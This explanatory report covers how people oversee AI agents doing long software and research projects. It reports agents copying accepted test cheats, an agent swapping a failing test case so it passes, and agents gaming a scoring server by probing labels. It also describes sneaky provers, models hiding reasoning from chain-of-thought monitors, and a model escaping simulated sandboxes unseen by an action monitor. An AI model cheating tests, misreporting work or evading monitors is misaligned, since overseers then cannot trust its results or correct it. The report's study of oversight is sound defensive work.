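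Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Approval encourages copying, but agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. A team that keeps its failed attempts so that agents in the next session can learn from them may therefore be passing on cheats.

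Restarts reduced the spread of cheating to new problems. Among agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if the first problem's record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. However, the second problem came with no earlier code. An agent resuming the same project would find the cheat in the files, which is closer to the experiments with a shared record.

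In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only the planted cheaters were assigned to neighbours at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

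Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. The warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Other Claude models may not resist cheating as well. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

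The experiments resemble real projects in some ways. Agents on the C compiler also read and built on one another's code, and merging a change into a shared program is much like labelling it accepted. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the problems were small. Above all, no honest program could pass, so p was zero and every accepted program was a cheat. Most tests in a real project are correct, so honest work usually passes and gives other agents a good example. The results apply most directly to the few requirements that agents can't meet honestly because a test is wrong or the task is too hard for them. Nobody has measured how often a first cheat gets accepted in working projects, and the 94% figure applies only after that happens.

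## How are agents that do research overseen when no test settles the result?

Most tests in a software project are correct, so an overseer learns a lot from whether a program passes them. Research seldom has such tests. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent whether payment reminders make customers pay sooner. The agent finds in the shop's records that customers who got a reminder took 41 days to pay on average, while those who got none took 18, and it reports that reminders don't work.

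The code and averages may be correct, but the shop sends reminders only to customers who are already late, so the agent has compared slow payers with prompt ones. A better experiment would remind a random half of the late customers. Someone would then have to judge whether a two-day gap between the halves could be due to chance, and whether the owner cares more about quick payment or about keeping customers who find reminders rude. A checker can confirm the arithmetic, but choosing the question, designing the experiment and interpreting the result take judgement.

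### Extra work in place of good judgement

Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research post on large software tasks that most research at AI companies is also not easy to verify, because the experiments that would check an idea are expensive or because people need judgement to come up with the idea, set up the experiments or interpret them. But some research tasks are easy to verify. An agent that writes a faster version of an experiment from a precise description can compare the two versions' outputs, and an agent that tries out prompts can score them on a cheap benchmark.

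The agents' poor judgement was the main obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate some small AI safety projects. They still completed pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks, often because Greenblatt had them work much more thoroughly than a person would. For example, an agent that can't tell which of twenty experiments matters can run all twenty. This helps only if the right experiment is among them, and it gives the overseer more results to read.

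In early 2026, Greenblatt expected agents to manage many weeks of well-specified safety research soon, but their judgement seemed to be improving much more slowly than their other abilities. One possible reason is that agents gain judgement mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, or from later training in a particular field, and it doesn't carry over well to other fields.

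### What OpenAI measured among its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher. These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in that time.

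People still gave the agents a lot of direction. Over the six months before the September report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

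In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without any intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

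These rates depend on how OpenAI decides what counts as success. For the September report, an agentic AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks where the classifier was uncertain. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can settle 60 of them, and 30 of those succeeded. The published rate would be 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The missing tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. A classifier can usually determine whether code ran, but it may not be able to determine whether an agent drew the right conclusion from an experiment. The rates are therefore probably most accurate for research that is easier to check.

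OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the new rates may not be comparable with the September ones. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That measure also relies partly on an AI's judgement, because Claude supplied some of the ratings.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rise from 23% to 46% may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, but monitoring grew from a tenth of delegated tasks to half, with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52%. Such a shift is plausible because OpenAI's researchers used agents much more for monitoring in August than in January.

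The figures could instead understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which may require more judgement than earlier tasks that would take a person just as long. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving old and new agents the same set of past tasks. Benchmarks already allow this kind of comparison, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks. But defining a task clearly enough for a benchmark removes much of the judgement it requires.

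In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would stay better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

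Researchers also talk to one another less about technical problems. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen because agents are good at fixing them, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This saves time, but a team that no longer hears about broken experiments may be slower to notice when many of them share a fault.

### Nine automated researchers and one score

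Research is much easier to automate when people can reduce a question to a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reduced a problem in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, to a score. The problem is how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

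In the main experiment, a small language model judged which of two chatbot answers was better and made many mistakes. The task was to use its judgements to train a larger model that would judge better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

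For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own closed-off environment, but all could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and send predictions to a separate server for scoring. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. The researchers didn't impose a workflow, because in earlier trials the agents had performed worse when given a fixed sequence of steps.

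In five days, the agents reached a score of 0.97 at a cost of roughly $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents' result is impressive, but they had several advantages. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting existing ones. They ran for about 800 hours combined, compared with 112 hours for the two researchers if each worked eight hours a day. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test that measured their success.

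Some agents tried to game the score. One submitted its predictions, changed a single answer from A to B, and submitted them again. If the score rose, B was correct. By repeating this for the five examples it was least sure of, the agent could extract their labels from the server. Another agent trained the same model many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest version, and used it to train the next generation. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

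The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries. It concludes that automated research needs evaluations the agents can't tamper with and people who inspect both the results and methods. Inspection matters because a trick that nobody recognised would have stayed in the results.

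Another way to check a method is to test it on new problems. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, though even that lower score was double the human baseline. Another of their top methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the researchers identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so they did not test the best method on Sonnet 4. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but also warn that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

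Anthropic suggests that agents may not need good judgement if they can try enough ideas cheaply. This is plausible for a problem with a score, because scoring eliminates most bad ideas before anyone has to read them. Greenblatt's approach of doing everything more thoroughly is similar, but without a score a person has to sort more of the ideas. Anthropic therefore expects the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from finding ideas to evaluating them. In this experiment, people had already supplied much of the judgement by choosing the problem, the score, the data and the starting directions.

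People could still follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas alien, including a method named overlap density. This method keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model already groups similar texts, and trains only on those. A person can understand it, even if they might not have thought of it. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying such methods than they would have needed to devise them.

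They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for outcomes. An agent might then find a method that scores well for reasons nobody can follow, and science would become "merely hill-climbing", or pushing a score upwards without learning why it rises. People would also find it harder to predict where such a method will fail. The researchers could investigate the poor result on Sonnet 4 more easily because they understood the method and could see which part had too little information.

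### What a proof checker settles

A checker can do more in mathematics than in any other field of research. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was also a version of the proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. OpenAI published both versions later that month, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

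To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, whether a person or an agent wrote it and however confident the explanation sounds.

Checking proofs in Lean largely removes the danger that an agent will retry until a wrong result passes. Lean almost never accepts an unsound proof of the formal statement, unless the kernel has a bug or someone has added a false axiom. To help catch false axioms, Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. An agent can therefore discard ten thousand attempts without making the accepted one less reliable.

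Proofs in ordinary mathematical language have no such protection. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. A sign error usually makes a later step in a proof invalid, and Lean catches that kind of mistake.

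But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an agent writes it as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q above N such that p − q is at most 2." The error is easy to miss. If p is the smaller prime, p − q is negative, so any two different primes above N satisfy the condition. The statement then follows at once from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but that proof would show nothing about twin primes.

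Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. For local smoothing, these include definitions of a wave and of several measures of its size. This takes skill, but it is far less reading than the whole proof, and the reader doesn't need to know how the agent found the proof.

Lean also leaves it to people to understand proofs. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn why a theorem is true and to find ideas to use elsewhere, but a correct formal proof may be almost unreadable. They also have to decide which theorems are worth proving. Still, an overseer of mathematical research can be sure that a result is true before understanding it, which is impossible in most other research. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the score was meant to measure how well a strong model learns from a weak one, but agents found many ways to raise it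 that had nothing to do with such learning.

### Right numbers from the wrong method

Scientists in other fields usually trust a result because they trust the method behind it. A reader who sees only an agent's final paper can't easily check whether the agent used the method the paper describes. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by nine AI agents. They found integrity defects in 114 of the papers, and none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. Six of the nine agents produced no paper that passed the integrity review.

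*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, looks more closely at how scientists find such problems. The research institute Data & Society published the study in July 2026. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks, and covers three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it before it starts.

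A task about fruit flies showed the value of an audit. The lab had filmed flies while a small light turned on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. An agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The proper method is to average the speeds for each fly, then average those results across the group. The agent's final numbers were close enough to the right answer to pass the automatic check.

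When the scientists reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another group of flies. The agent had also discarded the variation between flies, which scientists need to judge whether a difference might be due to chance.

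Audits of this kind take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question. Audits also happen after a mistake has been made, when later work may already depend on it.

Live monitoring could catch a mistake sooner, but the overseer has to interpret the record while it is still changing. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few cues that would reveal a serious problem, instead of everything the agent does. The lab's lead researcher had such a cue for a task in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves in opposite phase. If it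 doesn't, the researcher can see in seconds that something has already gone wrong.

The plot doesn't reveal every error. Two programming languages common in science number items differently, with Python starting from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code runs, the waves still alternate, and the labels look plausible, but each describes the wrong moment. A scientist has to know about this mistake to look for it.

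Steering means limiting and guiding an agent before it starts. A scientist can restrict which files it may use, limit its computing time, require approval for certain actions, or revise the plan with it. In the fly task, telling the agent to calculate each fly's average first would probably have prevented the shortcut. But the scientist would have had to foresee that the agent might skip such a basic step, which few people would think to mention.

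Passi and Singh conclude that users can't do all the oversight themselves. They want the companies that build agents to make the work easier to inspect and steer, and the organisations that deploy them to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find. These recommendations are sensible, but fieldwork in one lab can't establish how often agents take such shortcuts or how much each practice would help. The scientists there were also testing agents on tasks whose proper method they already knew. Few overseers will have that advantage, because people doing new research may still be working out the proper method.

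### An agenda for guiding research agents

Some AI safety researchers want to make this problem its own field, called human-guided agentic research. It would study how people can interpret and direct research by large groups of agents that work for days or weeks. Most work on supervising very capable AI looks for ways to have one model check another. The new field would instead concentrate on what people need to see and do, and would test its tools in user studies.

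Its proponents distinguish research with a measurable goal from research with only a general direction. Anthropic's agents had a measurable goal, since they could always check how far their score was from 1. A researcher who wants to know why a model behaves oddly has only a general direction. There is no score to improve, and the agents may follow dozens of different paths. If one agent mistakes a coding error for a discovery and records it in the shared notes, any work that builds on those notes may be worthless. The overseer needs to know which paths the agents explored, which ones they ignored, and where they made the important decisions.

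The proposed research covers infrastructure, such as ways to monitor agents, redirect them and verify their experiments independently. It also covers the design of displays that keep people from missing failures or simply following the agents' suggestions, and concepts and working practices for people who direct many agents at once. Little of this exists yet, and researchers who use agents for open-ended work often build their own tools.

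AI companies have strong reasons to make their researchers more productive, so a common objection to working on these tools is that the companies will build them anyway. Proponents suspect that many companies aim to automate research completely and will invest more in passive monitoring than in active guidance. Companies may also skip the user studies that would show whether a tool helps people catch errors or only helps them work faster. In the ParallelPilot experiment, developers completed more tasks with the tool but felt hardly any more in control, which supports this worry.

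Critics also point out that tools designed around the weaknesses of current models soon become outdated, as Anthropic's engineers have found with scaffolds. Findings about people should last longer, because someone who directs fifty agents has limited attention and will be tempted to accept a confident summary, whatever the model.

A deeper objection is that agents may acquire good judgement, and if they also reported honestly, people might need no special tools to direct them. Good research often departs from its original goal because the researcher has found something more important, and an overseer who treated every departure as an error would stop the researcher from pursuing it. Proponents of such tools reply that even excellent human researchers differ in what they consider important, and few organisations would let one work for a year without asking about progress. This is a good reason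 to stay in contact with agents but a weaker one for detailed supervision, since an occasional conversation might be enough if agents became as reliable as excellent researchers.

Human guidance may slow research down, but whether laboratories that keep people involved will lose to those that don't depends on how much the guidance contributes. OpenAI's researchers intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and in October agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks of that length. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. But if many of them prevented failures, a laboratory that stopped intervening would finish more work while getting fewer usable results.

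## What would an agent have to record for people to follow its work?

People can intervene usefully only if they can follow the work, so an obvious proposal is to require agents to make it legible. This could mean that people can understand the finished result, find out how the agents reached it, or see the agents' reasoning while the work is under way. These requirements are largely independent. For example, a program can be easy to read even if nobody can tell which tests the agents weakened while writing it.

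### Judging correctly or being persuaded

Whatever people read should help them accept correct work and reject incorrect work. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the first ability completeness and the second soundness, which are terms from the theory of proofs. Soundness requires readers to reject incorrect work even when its author is trying to fool them.

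A test has to measure both how often readers accept sound work and how often they reject unsound work, because a fluent explanation can improve one and damage the other. Suppose readers judge 50 sound and 50 unsound pieces of work. Without explanations, they accept 40 of the sound pieces and 20 of the unsound ones, so they are right 70 times. With explanations, they accept more of both, 48 and 28, but are still right 70 times.

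The readers of a finished result are the people who will use or change it. For the shop's invoicing program, they are the owner, the accountant and the next programmer. Researchers could plant faults in some copies of the program, then ask these readers which copies are faulty and what each copy would do with an unfamiliar invoice.

A record of how the agents worked is for someone who wasn't there, such as a reviewer, an investigator or the next session. To evaluate such a record, researchers could take projects whose full logs they have already studied and ask readers of the record, "Did any session weaken a test?" Some of the projects should contain no weakened test, because otherwise a reader who always answered yes would get a perfect score.

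An AI, called a monitor, reads most of an agent's visible reasoning because no person could keep up with it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as why the agent gave an answer or which steps it took. To test this, researchers could put the answer to a problem in an agent's instructions and see whether the monitor can tell if the agent used it. They could also run the same monitor without the reasoning to see how much the reasoning helps the monitor.

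### A record of 1,000 sessions

Suppose agents take 1,000 sessions to build the invoicing program. In 40 sessions they wrote the code in the final version, in 700 they made attempts that failed the tests, in 200 they wrote code that was later replaced, and in 60 they worked on the tests or merged code from other sessions. If each session produced 70,000 tokens, the average in the compiler project, a person would need about 3,500 hours to read everything.

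Reading only the 40 sessions would still take 140 hours, and the owner would miss the most important event in the project. In sessions 300 to 358, agents tried 59 times to make the program open an invoice from 2019, and the same test failed each time. In session 359, an agent replaced the 2019 invoice in the test with one from 2021, and the test passed. The agent wrote none of the program's code in that session, so the session doesn't appear in a list of those that contributed to the product.

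At the end, an agent writes a summary: the program handles five currencies, rounds tax on each item and opens saved invoices, and all 412 tests pass. Each statement is defensible, since the program does open saved invoices from 2021. The owner would need five further kinds of information:

| Entry | What it contains | Example | Question the summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The choice, the alternatives and the reason | Tax rounded on each item because the owner asked for it (session 112) | Is the rounding a requirement or an accident? |
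| Abandoned attempts | What the agents tried, how often, and what failed | 59 attempts to open a 2019 invoice, all failing one test | Which parts were hard? |
| Change to a test | The old and new versions, the reason, and how the final program does on the old one | 2019 invoice replaced with one from 2021; final program fails the old test | Does "all tests pass" cover the original tests? |
| Source of a claim | The document, command output or person behind it, or a note that there is none | French tax rate from an official page; Irish rate from the model's memory | Which facts has anyone checked? |
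| Known gap | What is missing or untested | No test of an invoice in two currencies | What should the owner try first? |

The scaffold can record much of this without relying on the agents' honesty. It can count attempts, save every version of the tests in a place agents can't edit, and run the final program against the old versions. It can also log which files and web pages each session opened, so people can spot a claim attributed to an official page that no session visited.

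Only the agents can supply reasons, and they have to do so before the session ends. The scaffold could reject a session's work until the agent had marked each requirement as done, not done or untested. An agent that glossed over skipped work, as Greenblatt's did, would then have to either disclose the gap or make a specific false statement that someone could check.

The record also has to be short. If it had 390 entries of about 40 words each, the owner could read it in roughly an hour, starting with the changed tests and the gaps. They could then compare 20 random entries with the full logs. If one entry in ten were false, the sample would contain at least one false entry 88% of the time. If only one of the 390 were false, the sample would include it about 5% of the time. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal careless or habitual misreporting, but they would usually miss a single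 lie about something important.

Later sessions might copy cheats from a record of failures, as Vaid's agents did. The scaffold could keep the full record for people and give later sessions only the lessons they need.

Such a record might not help owners catch many more faults. The clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. This record might do better because its most useful entries would come from the scaffold rather than the agent's own account, but it would need its own test with planted faults.

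### Training a model to be easy to check

A developer could also train a model to write work that others can check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems with known answers.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

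The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, whose pretraining had used about a thousandth as much computation. They instructed the prover to convince the verifier with either a correct solution, in the helpful role, or a wrong one, in the sneaky role.

Each round began with training the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones that sneaky provers had written in earlier rounds. The researchers then trained the prover against the new verifier, with this reward for each solution:

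reward = c × r × V if V is above 0, and −1 otherwise

V is the verifier's score for the solution minus the average for that batch of attempts at the problem. c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A wrong solution that scores two points above average therefore gets a reward of −2 in the helpful role and +2 in the sneaky role. A correct but unconvincing solution gets −1 in either role, so the helpful prover has to be clear as well as right. Each new verifier is trained on the tricks that fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to keep finding new ones.

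Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had on the model's solutions before training, although the model now solved many more problems. However, the method improved performance only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% without it.

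The evidence that people could resist a misleading model is much weaker. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, as its mistakes became subtler, though the researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws. They also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, because it had learned to persuade instead of solving the problems. The verifiers became harder to fool in later rounds, but the contractors' judgements did not improve significantly in another flawed pilot.

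The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked similarly with verifiers between about 60 and 1,000 times smaller than the prover. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. Solutions were accurate but also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check solutions at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They didn't tune every setup thoroughly, so other explanations are possible.

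Kirchner and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy from training for legibility might be avoidable if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tested this in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a separate "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and translation lowered this only to 56.9%. A single prover trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it also had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

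They ran no tests with people, so we don't know whether the translations helped human readers. They also counted a translation as faithful if it ended with the solver's answer, so the translator could have written a neat argument for an answer the solver guessed. If the argument is valid, readers can still trust the answer, but they would learn nothing about how the solver found it. For the invoicing program, a translator might produce clear code and documentation, but these couldn't replace the record of what happened in session 359.

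All these experiments also depended on problems with known answers. To train agents this way on projects of 1,000 sessions, a developer would need many finished projects whose faults it already knew.

### Watching the reasoning as the work happens

Most current models work through a task in step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before acting or answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, described this text as a rare opportunity to see when a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile.

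*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 study from the UK's AISI, draws on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. It concludes that the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring but is under significant pressure. Monitoring an agent's actions provides a minimum of oversight when harmful actions are obvious, but it isn't enough by itself. Methods that examine a model's internal computations are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

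The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. For example, agents currently store memories and communicate in text, but future ones might use lists of numbers that people can't read. This would particularly affect long projects, because people couldn't read the agents' progress notes either. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that the experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that think in text, and about whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm.

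Two abilities can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If the model can solve a problem without writing down steps, a monitor may find nothing to read. If it can control what its reasoning shows, it can leave out the incriminating part. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how training affects both abilities. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

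Results from earlier in 2026 had been more reassuring. OpenAI found that reasoning models at the time struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but all of the models had less when they had to reason for longer.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens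 of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, similar to the compiler agents' containers, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, the result suggests that watching actions is not a safe substitute for reading the reasoning.

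These findings suggest that a complicated deception lasting days would be hard to hide, because it would probably need a lot of written reasoning and models have difficulty keeping a subject out of very long reasoning. But replacing an inconvenient invoice in a test takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so a model could plausibly do it without writing anything suspicious. Frequent restarts also divide the project into shorter stretches of reasoning, which may be easier for the model to control. AISI's tests show what models can do when told to hide their reasoning, but not how often they hide it in ordinary work.

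The shop's owner may not be able to read the reasoning anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of May, OpenAI showed its customers only summaries of the chain of thought. Anthropic's settings varied by model, and its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A requirement for visible reasoning would therefore apply mainly to developers, who can run monitors on the original text. Outsiders would need evidence that those monitors work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The last condition is that the monitor catches harm. If several conditions fail, the earliest failure shows where the problem began.

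Questioning the model can get more out of the reasoning that remains. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitors the model's reasoning in response. This is a good reason to save complete session logs on a long project, even if nobody intends to read them, because a scaffold could reload session 359 and question the model about the test.

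Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to restore some of the monitorability that other training has damaged. They reward a model when its reasoning carries more information about what it goes on to produce. Penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it, and this reward avoids that danger because it doesn't involve a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It is too early to say whether the method would work as well in the much larger models that carry out long projects.

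### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires records and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and some safety components in products such as medical devices and machinery. The shop's invoicing program and the compiler would almost certainly fall outside these categories.

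Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, follow how the system works in use and monitor it after it goes on sale. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

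As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these rules from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the original dates may no longer hold.

Neither article requires anything like the record of 1,000 sessions. If agents built a recruitment system, Article 12 would cover what the finished system did with each application, but wouldn't require logs of the sessions in which the agents wrote it. The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must describe how it developed the system and explain the key design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. A provider whose agents worked through hundreds of restarts could give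 those reasons truthfully only if the agents had written them down at the time.

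## Can agents be trained on how they work rather than on what they deliver?

Requiring agents to write down their reasons doesn't ensure that they had good ones. Developers could try to address this in training, by rewarding agents for working in ways that people can follow and approve. Researchers have tested rewards of this kind since 2022, at first mostly to make models better at mathematics.

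### One reward or many

The two kinds of supervision differ in what earns a reward during reinforcement learning. Under outcome supervision, only the final result does:

total reward = R(final result)

Under process supervision, each of the T steps earns its own reward:

total reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Suppose an agent adds Irish tax to the shop's invoicing program in four steps. It recalls the tax rate from memory, writes the function, writes a test and runs it. The rate is out of date, so the invoices are wrong. Outcome supervision gives the whole attempt a zero, which discourages the three good steps along with the bad one. Process supervision could score the steps 0, 1, 1 and 1, which would discourage only the first. Machine learning researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which steps led to a result.

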